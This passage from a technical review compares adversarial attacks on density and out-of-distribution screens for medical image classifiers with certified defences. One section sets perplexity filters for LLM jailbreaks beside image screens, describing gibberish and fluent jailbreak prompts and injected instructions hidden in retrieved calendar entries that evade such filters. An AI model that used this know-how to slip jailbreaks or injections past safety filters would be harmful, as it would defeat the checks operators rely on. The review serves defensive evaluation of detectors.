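
Here $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{a}'$ are the features of two attacked images, $\mathbf{n}$ and $\mathbf{n}'$ are the features of two clean images, and $k$ is a similarity measure that is 1 for identical features and close to 0 for distant ones. The MMD is zero when the two populations match. The attacker sums the MMD over all layers and combines it with the classification loss.

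This prevents the overshoot that gave HFC an AUC of 0. Suppose the attack moved every image to the centre of the clean features. The attacked images would have a similarity of 1 to one another. If clean images have a similarity of 0.25 to one another and 0.5 to the centre, the squared MMD is $1 + 0.25 - 1 = 0.25$. The attacker can lower it only by spreading the attacked images out as clean images are.

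Kaya and colleagues changed each pixel of CIFAR-10 photographs by at most about 8 grey levels, and 97% of their attacks produced the intended label. A kernel density detector had to reject 40% of clean photographs to catch 95% of those attacked with ordinary PGD. It had to reject 95% of clean photographs to catch the same share of those attacked with the new method, which is no better than guessing. For a detector that uses a Gaussian mixture for each class, the share of clean photographs rejected rose from 34% to 92%.

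Tests that compare whole groups of attacked and clean images should reveal an overshoot even if a one-sided screen misses it. With 100 images in each group, such tests at individual layers raised an alarm at most 3% of the time on this classifier, although they had detected ordinary PGD every time. A more specialised test reached 78%, but it needed 2,000 attacked images, half of them for tuning. If an attacker submits only one altered scan, the hospital has no group to test, but the attacker could still prepare that scan together with 249 others on their own computer.

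The attack had to target every layer to avoid detection. When the researchers matched the features only at the fifth layer, the test at that layer raised an alarm 3% of the time, but the test at the fourteenth layer raised one every time. This suggests that Liang and colleagues' foreign images, which match a scan only at the last layer, might be easy to detect at an earlier one.

Keeping the classifier's weights secret also helped. When the attack was built on one ResNet-50 and used against another, only 46% of the images fooled the second classifier, and the tests detected groups of 100 images up to 84% of the time. As with HFC, matching features in a substitute classifier doesn't ensure that they match in the victim classifier.

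An attack on images from a different dataset also worked with changes of at most about 2.5 grey levels. Kaya and colleagues altered photographs of house numbers so that their features matched those of CIFAR-10 images. Before the attack, a detector had to reject 19% of normal images to catch 95% of the house numbers. Afterwards, it had to reject 95% of normal images to catch the same share of house numbers. The detector uses the classifier's outputs rather than a density, but the experiment shows that small changes are sometimes enough for images from another dataset to evade detection. Repeating the experiment on scans would be a harder test than HFC, but medical features are easy to move, which gives some reason to expect the attack to succeed.

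### Evidence from 2026

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) repeats the basic result on photographs, changing each one so much that people no longer recognise it while the classifier keeps its original label. A Mahalanobis screen set to reject 5% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs detected all of these images. After Borji added the Mahalanobis distance to the loss with a weight of only 0.001, the screen detected none, and the classifier still gave every image its original label.

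A second screen, fitted to different photographs, failed in the same way. Both screens used features from the same classifier, whose weights the attacker knew, so the Gaussians fitted to those features should be nearly the same. The result confirms that keeping the screen's own mean and covariance secret offers little protection, but Borji goes a little far in concluding that an attacker only needs to know that a feature-distance screen is in use.

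The attack was also easier than a misclassification attack because the classifier's label was already correct. Even so, a weight of 0.1 on the screen was too high, and only 16% of the images kept their label.

In radiology, *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* accepts, citing earlier research, that the Mahalanobis distance is vulnerable to adaptive attacks. It argues that its own detector, which adds noise to each scan, is safer because attackers would struggle to make a perturbation that withstands noise. The attack by Kaya and colleagues gives reason to doubt this, because they ran it unchanged against an earlier detector that also relies on noise. To catch 95% of attacked photographs, that detector had to reject 88% of clean ones, compared with 56% under PGD. The two detectors use noise differently, so this result doesn't refute the radiology paper's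 argument, but it shows that an attack can weaken a noise-based detector without being designed for it.

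## How far the comparison with perplexity filters for text holds

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request it normally refuses. Some operators screen for jailbreaks with a perplexity filter, a density screen for text that scores each prompt with a language model and rejects the prompt if the score is too high. Researchers have tested these filters repeatedly since 2023. Density screens for scans use the same arithmetic, but most of the numbers from the text filters don't transfer to them because tokens and pixels differ so much.

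### Whole-prompt and windowed filters

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The perplexity of a prompt of $T$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(\mathbf{x}) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\Big)$$

Uesato and colleagues' PixelCNN averaged 3.02 bits per dimension on ordinary photographs, which is a perplexity of about 8 per pixel value by the same formula.

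A whole-prompt filter compares the prompt's perplexity with a threshold. Suppose a prompt has ten ordinary tokens with an NLL of 3 nats each, so its perplexity is $e^3$, or about 20. Adding ten odd tokens at 8 nats each raises the mean to 5.5 nats and the perplexity to about 245. But if the prompt has 200 ordinary tokens, the same ten odd tokens raise the perplexity only from about 20 to about 25.

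A windowed filter avoids this dilution. It cuts the prompt into chunks of, say, ten tokens and rejects the prompt if any chunk has too high a perplexity. A chunk that contains only the odd tokens has a perplexity of 2,981, however long the rest of the prompt is. Even if a cut splits the odd tokens in half, the two chunks containing them each have a perplexity of 245.

### The tests of 2023

The early tests used an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, in which an optimiser appends a string of tokens to a request, usually one that looks like gibberish. For *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (2023), Alon and Kamfonas generated 1,407 such prompts and scored them with GPT-2, an older language model. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and all the relevant ones were above 200.

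Alon and Kamfonas had difficulty with ordinary prompts. They collected about 175,000, and some scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were very short, and high scores were particularly common when a short prompt contained code, mathematics, misspellings or a language other than English. Short prompts score high partly because their NLL is averaged over fewer tokens, so the average varies more. If the NLL of a token has a mean of 3 nats and a standard deviation of 3, and tokens vary independently, a prompt two standard deviations above average has a perplexity of 294 if it is five tokens long but only 47 if it is fifty.

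Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on the perplexity and length of each prompt. It detected 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in the test set, and their reported scores imply about one false alarm among roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts. But it missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of filter in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity found in a collection of harmful requests with no attack string attached. Both filters therefore accept all of those requests, since they are meant only to detect the attack string and the language model is left to refuse the request. On five language models, both filters stopped at least 99% of the optimiser's prompts in nearly every test. The whole-prompt filter also flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions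 on average, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%, with a rate of 16% on one model. Jain and colleagues call this heavy-handed and suggest passing flagged prompts to other defences instead of discarding them.

They also tried an adaptive attack that aimed for both a jailbreak and low perplexity. The optimiser struggled to achieve both, and had more trouble with the windowed filter than with the whole-prompt one. This surprised them because they would have expected an image optimiser to meet such a combined objective quickly. They warned that text optimisers might improve rapidly, or might not.

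### The tests of 2025 and 2026

These filters work less well against fluent adversarial text, because its perplexity is about the same as that of ordinary text. In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested a whole-prompt filter against nine sets of attacks. It let through 62% of the prompts from Zou and colleagues' optimiser and 100% of those in the other eight sets. The attacks' average success rate on one language model was 23.7% without the filter and 23.9% with it. The filter did have the lowest false alarm rate of the 13 guardrail configurations compared.

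The 62% is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect result from 2023, since Wang and colleagues set the threshold by the same rule as Jain and colleagues. The rule may be part of the reason, because it sets the threshold at the score of the oddest request in a collection, and one unusual request can therefore make the filter much more lenient. The language models under attack also differed.

A perplexity filter can still fail when its threshold is set from harmless text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a test of such a filter against instructions that an attacker hides in material the model retrieves, such as a calendar entry. The threshold rejected 1% of harmless texts, yet the best attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, even though the attacker had not adapted to the filter. The paper treats 1% as a high false alarm rate, whereas research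 on density screens for images often uses 5%.

The most recent test is in *Breaking the Assumptions*, where Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) ran a filter with a ten-token window on fluent jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. It raised no perplexity alarm in 3,000 records, but these come from only 100 prompts, each counted for six language models and five thresholds. The filter reads only the prompt, so changing the model behind it adds no information. Zero alarms in 100 prompts is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3%.

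*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) suggests that readable jailbreaks have low perplexity while harmless prompts can have fairly high perplexity, so a perplexity filter can rate a harmless prompt as more suspicious than a jailbreak. Glow, a density model for images, similarly assigned a higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the photographs it was trained on.

Perplexity filters still have some value. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes low perplexity as a de facto constraint on attackers, since a filter at least rules out the most obvious gibberish.

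### Tokens and pixels

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but has to swap a token for another from a fixed vocabulary, which in GPT-2 has 50,257 entries. For an image, a small step along the gradient usually improves the attacker's objective, whereas for text the gradient only helps identify replacements that might work, and the optimiser has to try them out. Digital images also have a fixed set of brightness levels, but 256 or 4,096 levels are close enough together that rounding rarely matters much.

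Raising the limit on changes to the input helps an attacker more reliably with images than with text. An attacker who may change each pixel by 8 grey levels can make every change that a limit of 4 allows, with about the same amount of computation. With text, as Jain and colleagues point out, allowing more tokens enlarges the space that the optimiser must search, so a longer attack string isn't necessarily better for the same amount of computation.

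In text, the length of the input also helps detect attacks. The classifier by Alon and Kamfonas worked because the attack strings made prompts longer, while the ordinary prompts with extreme perplexity scores were mostly short. A medical classifier usually resizes every scan to the same number of pixels, so a screen can't use length, but an attacker also can't add pixels to dilute a suspicious region.

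For both text and images, the probability measures how predictable the words or pixels are rather than what they mean. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example using GPT-2. The sentence "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137. Replacing "good" with "bad" reverses the meaning and raises the perplexity to 237, but misspelling it as "goodd" raises it to 1,045. Similarly, random noise makes an X-ray much less probable under a pixel model without changing the diagnosis, while a small tumour changes the diagnosis but hardly affects the probability.

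Scores also depend on how the software divides the input. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model* notes that perplexities from different language models aren't comparable, probably in part because models split text into different tokens. Suppose two models give the same odd string a total NLL of 24 nats. If one splits it into three tokens and the other into six, the first gives a perplexity of 2,981 and the second gives 55, which may be low enough for the string to pass the filter. Le Lan and Dinh describe a related problem with image formats, although changing the format alters the density itself and not just the average per token.

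A chest X-ray screen has one advantage over a text filter, which is that it has to accept a much narrower range of inputs. People legitimately send language models code, poems, equations and single words, whereas the screen only has to accept frontal chest films, which radiographers take in a standard position. Its model can learn where the ribs and heart should be, and a wrist X-ray differs from that pattern much more than gibberish differs from some computer code.

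### A lesion in a large image

Standard positions help less when the abnormality is small. A lesion of 20 by 20 pixels fills 0.6% of a 256 by 256 image. If the model finds every pixel of the lesion less probable by one nat, the mean NLL of the image rises by

$$\frac{400 \times 1}{65{,}536} \approx 0.006 \text{ nats}$$

The ten odd tokens raised the mean of the short prompt by 2.5 nats, about 400 times as much.

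A small shift in the mean can still be detectable, because averaging over many pixels also reduces random variation. In the earlier example, where every pixel is an independent Gaussian, the total log-density of a normal image has a standard deviation of 181 nats. The lesion adds 400 nats, or 2.2 standard deviations, so a screen might detect it. But real images vary much more than independent noise would. When Uesato and colleagues set PixelCNN to reject 1% of clean photographs, the threshold was 1.15 nats per pixel value above the average, nearly 190 times the lesion's shift.

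Medical scans probably vary less than those photographs, but harmless differences between scans can still outweigh a lesion. The table gives some rough calculations.

| Difference from a normal scan | Shift in mean NLL (nats per pixel or voxel) |
|---|---|
| Lesion of 20 × 20 pixels in a 256 × 256 image | +0.006 |
| Lesion of 20 × 20 × 20 voxels in a 256 × 256 × 256 volume | +0.0005 |
| Scanner noise 10% stronger | +0.105 |
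| Background fills 60% of the image instead of 50% | −0.25 |
| 12-bit file instead of 8-bit | up to +2.77 |

The noise figure assumes that the model predicts each pixel with a Gaussian error that matches the scanner's usual noise. Noise that is 10% stronger makes the average squared error 21% larger, which adds 0.105 nats. A lower radiation dose or an older detector could easily cause a change of that size.

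The background figure is based on an assumed NLL of 0.5 nats per pixel for the empty area around the patient and 3 for tissue. A slimmer patient leaves more of the image empty, so the whole scan looks more probable. This is a mild form of the effect Serrà and colleagues found, in which simple images get a high likelihood. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that complexity strongly affects diffusion models too. A slim patient with a lesion could therefore score as more normal than a large patient without one.

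Bit depth affects the NLL because a 12-bit file has 4,096 brightness levels, 16 for every level in an 8-bit file. If noise spreads a pixel evenly over those 16 levels, no model can predict which one it will take, and the pixel's NLL rises by $\ln 16$, or 2.77 nats. Subtracting the compressed size of the image would remove some of this increase, but *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) presents this correction for images that share a bit depth. A hospital would need to convert all its scans to one depth before scoring them.

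Intensity windowing is a further problem with CT scans. The scanner records a far wider range of brightness than a monitor can show, so software displays only part of it. A window for the brain might cover 80 units of a scale that runs to thousands, and everything outside it turns pure black or white. This removes detail and makes large areas uniform, which raises the likelihood that the density model assigns to the image. If the density filter scores the windowed image but the classifier uses the full range, an attacker can alter values outside the window that affect the classifier without changing the image the filter scores.

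A lesion makes up an even smaller share of a three-dimensional volume, and the attacker has almost 17 million values to change. But neighbouring slices look alike, so a model of the whole volume could detect a disturbance that doesn't continue from one slice to the next. A screen that scores each slice separately would miss this inconsistency.

These calculations concern the disease itself, or an attack confined to a lesion. An oblivious attack usually spreads noise over the whole image. This noise raises the mean far more, and is the closest image equivalent of a string of gibberish tokens. An attacker who wants to hide a disease may have an even easier task, because removing the signs of a lesion tends to make a film more probable.

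### Scoring the image piece by piece

To reduce dilution, the screen can score small areas separately, as the windowed filter does for text. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* describes an even finer method for text, which flags suspicious individual tokens. For a scan, suppose the screen divides the 256 by 256 image into 64 patches of 32 by 32 pixels and rejects the image if any patch scores too high. A lesion that falls inside one patch raises that patch's mean by 0.39 nats, compared with 0.006 for the mean of the whole image. If the lesion lies across the corner where four patches meet, each patch's mean rises by only 0.10 nats, so the designer might want overlapping patches.

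More patches also mean more chances of a false alarm. If each of the 64 patches raised a false alarm on 5% of clean scans, independently of the others, 96% of clean scans would have at least one. For the whole scan to have a 5% false alarm rate, each patch could raise a false alarm on only about one in 1,250 clean scans. That requires a much higher threshold, which loses some of the sensitivity gained by using patches.

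A patch on the edge of a rib is harder to predict than one in the empty background, so a single threshold for all patches would work badly. Because patients stand or lie in standard positions, the designer can set a separate threshold for each part of the image. A text filter can't do the same for each word position, because prompts have no standard layout. Differences in body size and posture limit how precise the image thresholds can be.

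Local scoring should therefore help with small accidental abnormalities. Whether it would stop an informed attacker is less clear, because the attacker can add a penalty for each patch that exceeds its threshold. Keeping 64 scores constant still leaves 65,472 independent directions in which to change the image, at least for very small changes. The text optimiser's poor results against the windowed filter are weak evidence here, because it had trouble keeping perplexity low in the first place. A fair test would attack the same medical classifier twice, once behind a whole-image screen and once behind a patch-based one, with a penalty written for each screen.

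### What carries over to scans

An optimiser can target any score it can compute, in both text and images. *Lessons from Defending Gemini* tested three attacks against eight defences, and the adaptive version of the attack did at least as well as the ordinary one in 16 of the 24 combinations. The report's tentative explanation for the other eight is that the defence made the objective hard to optimise, not that it was secure. The medical evidence that attacks can target the score is stronger, because attacks that accounted for feature density reversed a Mahalanobis screen's ranking of chest X-rays.

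A perplexity filter's detection rate on text doesn't predict how many altered X-rays a density screen would catch, whether the filter catches 99% of gibberish strings or misses every fluent jailbreak. Even within text, the same rule for setting the threshold gave a detection rate of nearly 100% in one study and 38% in another.

Text and image attacks also differ in how much computation they need. Jain and colleagues estimate that the text attack takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images. Their budget was 513,000 model evaluations, while an image attack can succeed with a single gradient. Stronger image attacks often take 100 steps, which narrows the gap to under four orders of magnitude. The gap can disappear when the attacker has no usable gradients, since the trial-based attack on PixelDefend could need about 819,000 estimates for one photograph.

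Attackers also use a model's weights differently in the two settings. Someone who has a language model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing and then doesn't need a jailbreak, so Jain and colleagues consider attacks with full access less interesting for text. Retraining a copy of a hospital's classifier achieves nothing, because the hospital still uses the original. An attacker would instead use the copy to compute changes to a scan, so full access remains a serious concern in medicine.

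Human review of flagged inputs also differs between text and scans. A person who opens a flagged prompt can easily spot a string of gibberish, and any change to a token is visible. Jain and colleagues note that people don't normally check the inputs to a language model, so there is little value in making such an attack invisible. A scan altered to cause a misclassification looks like an ordinary film, so the reviewer might dismiss the alarm as one of the day's 50 false ones. The reviewer can still defeat the attack by reading the film afresh, because a collapsed lung remains visible after a change of one grey level per pixel. But this takes radiologist time that the classifier may have been meant to save.

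## Defences tested against informed attackers, and protection outside the model

A few detectors come with a mathematical guarantee that holds against every attack within its stated limits, including attacks not yet invented. Most others have only withstood particular attacks, which is much weaker evidence. Both kinds are designed to identify bad images from their pixels. A hospital can also protect the image file, so that software can detect any change without assessing whether the scan looks normal.

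### A guarantee based on pixel density

Liang and colleagues brought the AUC of nine detectors close to 50%, but they could not break Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU). Its designers, Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, add two density models to an ordinary classifier. Both are mixtures of 100 Gaussians over the pixels. One describes normal images, and the other describes foreign images, for which they used a collection of 80 million small photographs. In their experiments, the probability of diagnosis $y$ is

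$$p(y \mid \mathbf{x}) = \frac{p_{\text{class}}(y \mid \mathbf{x})\, p_{\text{in}}(\mathbf{x}) + \tfrac{1}{M}\, p_{\text{out}}(\mathbf{x})}{p_{\text{in}}(\mathbf{x}) + p_{\text{out}}(\mathbf{x})}$$

where $M$ is the number of diagnoses and $p_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's own answer. If the normal density is much higher than the foreign one, the classifier's answer passes through almost unchanged. If the foreign density is much higher, every diagnosis gets a probability of about $1/M$. The screen rejects images whose highest probability, the confidence, is low. With 10 diagnoses, the confidence can't exceed 11% once the foreign density is 89 times the normal one, whatever the classifier does.

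The guarantee depends on Meinke and Hein making every foreign Gaussian at least twice as wide as every normal one. Far from the training data, both densities are tiny, but the normal density shrinks much faster, so the confidence must approach $1/M$. Ordinary networks can instead become arbitrarily confident as an image moves away from the training data.

A second guarantee covers every image in a ball of radius $R$ around a chosen image. If a Gaussian centre is at distance $d$ from the chosen image, its distance from any image in the ball is between $d - R$ and $d + R$. To bound the density ratio, Meinke and Hein assume that every normal centre is as close as these limits allow and every foreign centre is as far away as they allow. Usually no single image meets both conditions, so the bound is conservative.

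They tested this guarantee on 200 images of random noise per dataset. Around each image, they computed the largest ball in which CCU's confidence is provably at most 1.1 times the minimum, then ran PGD inside it, with 500 steps and 50 restarts, against CCU and nine other methods. On CIFAR-10, a single-layer Mahalanobis screen separated unaltered noise from photographs with an AUC of 100.0%, but the attack lowered the AUC to 0.0%. CCU stayed at 100.0% on all five datasets, as the guarantee ensured. The comparison favours CCU because its guarantee determined the size of the balls.

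### Which images the density guarantee leaves out

The standard Gaussian example makes the limits of the first guarantee easier to see. Suppose normal images of 65,536 pixels follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 per pixel, and foreign images follow one with the same centre and a standard deviation of 2. At a distance $r$ from the centre, the log-ratio of the two densities is

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{in}}}{p_{\text{out}}} = 65{,}536 \ln 2 - \tfrac{3}{8}\, r^2$$

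This is zero at $r \approx 348$, while normal images lie at about 256. Images well beyond 348 get a low confidence. The blank grey square at the centre has the highest ratio, so the density models don't limit the classifier's confidence there. Nor do they limit it for the flat square and the checkerboard from the earlier discussion of typicality, which are both at a distance of exactly 256. The classifier may still give such images a low confidence, but no theorem guarantees it.

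In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) later attacked CCU themselves. Their attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 grey levels. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, CCU's AUC fell from 97.1% to 14.8% on house numbers and from 99.3% to 38.2% on photographs of classrooms. On random noise it stayed at 100.0%. This largely explains why Liang and colleagues failed, if they started from noise as they did in most of their other experiments. They give no figures for the attempt. CCU is therefore secure against attacks that start from noise but vulnerable to attacks that start from real photographs, which are much more like a wrist X-ray than noise is.

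Bitterwolf and colleagues got nothing useful from the ball guarantee at this budget, probably because of how CCU measures distance. Like the Mahalanobis distance, its metric gives more weight to directions in which normal images vary little. The metric sets a floor on variance at one millionth of the largest, so a change in the least variable direction can count 1,000 times as much as an equally large change in the most variable one. Suppose the most variable direction has a standard deviation of 7, which puts the floor at a standard deviation of 0.007. A change of 0.01 in each of 3,072 pixel values has an ordinary length of 0.55, but could have a length of 79 in CCU's metric. A typical normal image is at most about 55 from the mean in that metric, so a ball that contains every permitted change would be larger than the region normal images typically occupy.

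High-dimensional scans make this worse. A covariance matrix for a 256 by 256 pixel X-ray has about 2.1 billion distinct entries. A collection of 5,863 chest X-rays, the number Yao and colleagues used, varies in at most 5,862 directions. In the other 59,674, the measured variance is zero and the floor determines how much a change counts. Adding shifted or mirrored copies of the X-rays, as Meinke and Hein did with their photographs, would add variation in some of these directions.

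### Guarantees within a small budget

Bitterwolf and colleagues proved a bound directly on the classifier's confidence, without using a density model. Their method, Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection (GOOD), uses interval bound propagation, which tracks a range of values through the network instead of a single value.

Interval arithmetic always gives a safe upper bound, but the bound can be too high because the method ignores that features depend on the same pixels. Suppose two pixels have brightness 0.5 and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1, so each lies between 0.4 and 0.6. One feature is the first pixel minus the second, with negative results set to zero. Another is the second minus the first, treated the same way. Each feature lies between 0 and 0.2, so if the next layer adds them, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0.4. The true maximum is 0.2, because only one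 of the features can be positive at a time. This excess tends to grow with every layer.

The network can learn to keep the excess small. During training, GOOD computes the upper bound on confidence around each foreign photograph and penalises the network if that bound is high. The next table gives results, in per cent, for CIFAR-10 classifiers with CIFAR-100 as the foreign images and a budget of 0.01. The attacks were Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, run with 500 steps and five restarts, and attacks transferred from other models.

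| Training method | Classifier accuracy | AUC, unaltered | AUC, attacked | AUC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1 | 84.3 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Low confidence on foreign images | 90.7 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
| Low confidence on attacked foreign images | 89.3 | 90.7 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| CCU | 91.6 | 93.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| GOOD, easiest 80% of foreign images | 90.1 | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| GOOD, all foreign images | 90.1 | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

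The true worst case lies between the last two columns. A better attack could lower the attacked figure, but no attack within the budget could bring it below the guaranteed one. A guarantee of 0.0% means that the method proves nothing, not that the screen fails. For GOOD on all foreign images, the two figures are only half a point apart, so the worst case is known almost exactly, and at 54% it is barely better than guessing.

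The guarantee is much stronger when normal and foreign images look less alike. With house numbers as the normal images and CIFAR-10 as the foreign ones, the AUC was 99.7% without an attack and provably at least 98.1% under any change of up to 0.03, or 7.65 grey levels. With digits as the normal images and letters as the foreign ones, the AUC was 99.0% without an attack, but the guaranteed minimum was only 3.3% under changes of up to 0.3, which is a very large limit. Bitterwolf and colleagues ran no experiments on scans, but a chest classifier that receives wrist films might resemble the house-number case, and one that receives chest films with an unfamiliar disease might be closer to the CIFAR pair.

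GOOD also needs a set of foreign training images that contains no normal ones. The large photograph collection contained some pictures of the same animals and vehicles as CIFAR-10. Forcing low confidence on those pictures also lowered confidence on normal images, which is probably why the unaltered AUC dropped to 70.0%. Applying the strict bound only to the easiest 80% of foreign images avoided most of the damage. A hospital that used a mixed archive as its foreign collection would have to remove the ordinary chest films first.

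The guarantee covers only OOD attacks. It bounds the confidence around foreign images but doesn't protect altered versions of genuine scans. This narrower aim is also why it reduces accuracy so little. An earlier method that used the same kind of bound to certify the labels of normal CIFAR-10 photographs against changes of up to 2 grey levels reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with about 90% for GOOD. Tramèr's reduction doesn't cover foreign images, so it doesn't rule out such a small loss of accuracy.

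For medical use, the size of the budget may be the more serious limit, because an OOD attack doesn't need to be invisible if nobody looks at the image. Liang and colleagues changed the foreign images for the two medical classifiers by roughly 7 to 23 grey levels per value, well above the 2.5 levels covered by the CIFAR-10 guarantee. Bitterwolf and colleagues report that their guarantees extend surprisingly well to larger budgets than those used in training, but no small budget covers a new image that an attacker draws from scratch.

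### Separating the guarantee from the classifier

Interval bounds become too loose in deep networks, so GOOD uses fairly shallow ones. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, point out that its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is far below that of the best classifiers, and that it doesn't scale to ImageNet. Their own method, ProoD, leaves the classifier alone and certifies a second, simpler network that estimates the probability $q$ that an image is normal. The combined output is

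$$p(y \mid \mathbf{x}) = p_{\text{class}}(y \mid \mathbf{x})\, q(\mathbf{x}) + \tfrac{1}{K}\big(1 - q(\mathbf{x})\big)$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. This has the same form as CCU, but a trained network replaces the density ratio. Since $p_{\text{class}}$ is at most 1, the confidence can't exceed $\tfrac{K-1}{K}\, q + \tfrac{1}{K}$. If the certificate shows that $q$ stays below 0.05 everywhere within the budget, a ten-class system has a confidence of at most 14.5%, even if the attacker has complete control of the classifier. The classifier can be as deep as its designer likes, because the proof never looks inside it.

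Meinke and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy or of ordinary OOD detection, but the guarantee weakens if the detector is adjusted for foreign images being rare. They train the second network as though half of all images were foreign. A designer can then adjust it to the expected share by adding a constant to its output before that output is converted to a probability. If one scan in 1,000 is foreign, the adjustment multiplies the odds of being normal by 999. The certified limit then rises from 0.05 to 0.98, and the confidence limit from 14.5% to 98.3%. The adjustment preserves the ranking of images by $q$, so a hospital could still screen on $q$ alone. But it would then not use the classifier's own confidence, and Meinke and colleagues found that the two parts work much better together than separately.

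Like GOOD, ProoD doesn't protect genuine scans. Meinke and colleagues exclude them deliberately, arguing that an invisible change should never make a foreign image count as normal, whereas a slightly altered normal image can reasonably remain normal.

### Detectors trained on attacks

Training on attacked images often produces higher AUCs than certified training, but without proving robustness. The third method in the table above attacks each foreign image during training and teaches the network to have low confidence on the result. Its AUC under attack was 74.5%, well above that of any certified method on that pair of datasets. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that such figures may be too high, even though they worked to make their attack strong. Meinke and colleagues later found that better-adapted attacks broke two published defences.

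*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) reviews several detectors of this kind. It singles out ADT, which trains a separate discriminator to resist strong attacks, as significantly better than its predecessors. ADT was tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and none of the detectors in the overview was trained on medical images. The paper also notes that these methods take a lot of computation.

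Training classifiers to resist misclassification attacks doesn't protect against OOD attacks. Liang and colleagues combined six CIFAR-10 classifiers that were trained on attacked photographs and still labelled 89.9% of clean ones correctly. The detector rejected images when the averaged prediction was too uncertain. The attack started from random noise and gave every noise image the same classifier scores as a real photograph, which reduced the detector's AUC to 50.0%, or chance level. The changes were large, typically about 46 grey levels per pixel value, but the images still looked like noise.

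Liang and colleagues had a more encouraging result with an energy-based model, a classifier that also learns an unnormalised density. During training, the model generates samples and learns to give them a lower density than real images. When the attack started from noise, many of the images it produced resembled CIFAR-10 photographs, so they were hardly out-of-distribution any more. An ideal density screen would behave like this, since an attacker could evade it only by making an image that really looks normal. But when the attack started from a coloured spiral, the images looked like nothing in CIFAR-10 and the AUC of the density score was 55.9%. Liang and colleagues consider these models promising if the computation required for training is acceptable.

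They are less hopeful about collecting foreign images and training a detector to recognise them, because there are too many kinds of foreign image to sample. GOOD's guarantees show that some protection can generalise from one foreign collection to others, at least for small changes to the images, but an attacker can still search for kinds of image the collection left out.

The results on scans are worse. Levy and colleagues tested three medical defences besides the two Gaussian screens. One was an ensemble of classifiers trained on attacked CT slices of lung nodules. Its accuracy fell from 80.4% under the original attack to 0% under Levy and colleagues' attack.

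### Sixteen detectors against ordinary attacks

Many hospitals would prefer a detector they can add to a finished classifier without retraining it. Lorenz and colleagues tested 16 such detectors, including the Mahalanobis score of Lee and colleagues. All the attacks were oblivious, meaning they were not designed to evade the detectors, so the results are only upper limits on how well the detectors would perform against informed attackers.

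The table shows AUCs in per cent for five of the detectors on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier. FGSM and PGD could change each pixel by up to 4 grey levels. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the patch attack can change the pixels in a 60 by 60 square by any amount.

| Detector | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.95 | 52.9 | 49.2 | 90.0 |
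| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 95.2 | 73.3 | 65.1 | 51.0 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 55.7 | 68.4 | 58.1 | 48.4 |
| Energy of the classifier's scores | 0.1 | 74.4 | 63.8 | 10.6 |
| Highest class probability | 4.1 | 70.5 | 60.8 | 22.2 |

The Mahalanobis screen detects PGD attacks almost perfectly but does no better than chance against DeepFool, so testing it only against PGD would be misleading. This difference is consistent with the earlier explanation that PGD keeps pushing the features outwards after the label has changed, whereas DeepFool stops close to the decision boundary. Lorenz and colleagues cite work that attributes the robustness of Mahalanobis scores to their use of covariance. That robustness is limited, since attacks that held the features in place on chest X-rays reduced the AUC to 0.0%.

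The figures in the last two rows are near zero because PGD produces extremely high confidence in the wrong label, and these detectors treat high confidence as a sign of a normal image. An upper limit on confidence would probably catch many of these images, as long as the attacker didn't know about it.

Lorenz and colleagues propose four levels of testing. The first uses strong attacks with settings that don't weaken them, which excludes FGSM because it takes only one step. The second adds larger datasets and models than the usual ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. At the third, designers think through how an attacker would respond to the detector, for example by replacing a part that has no gradient with a smooth approximation. The fourth uses attacks adapted to the detector, including OOD attacks. They want every new detector to pass through the first level, and they don't regard the fourth as the ultimate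 goal of OOD detection. That is reasonable for a screen meant to catch accidental mix-ups, but only the fourth level tests a company's claim that its screen protects against tampering.

### What a convincing adaptive test needs

The attacker's objective has to match the screen as the hospital would run it. With a lower limit $\tau_1$ and an upper limit $\tau_2$ on the score, a suitable penalty is

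$$\max\big(0,\; \tau_1 - s(\mathbf{x}')\big) + \max\big(0,\; s(\mathbf{x}') - \tau_2\big)$$

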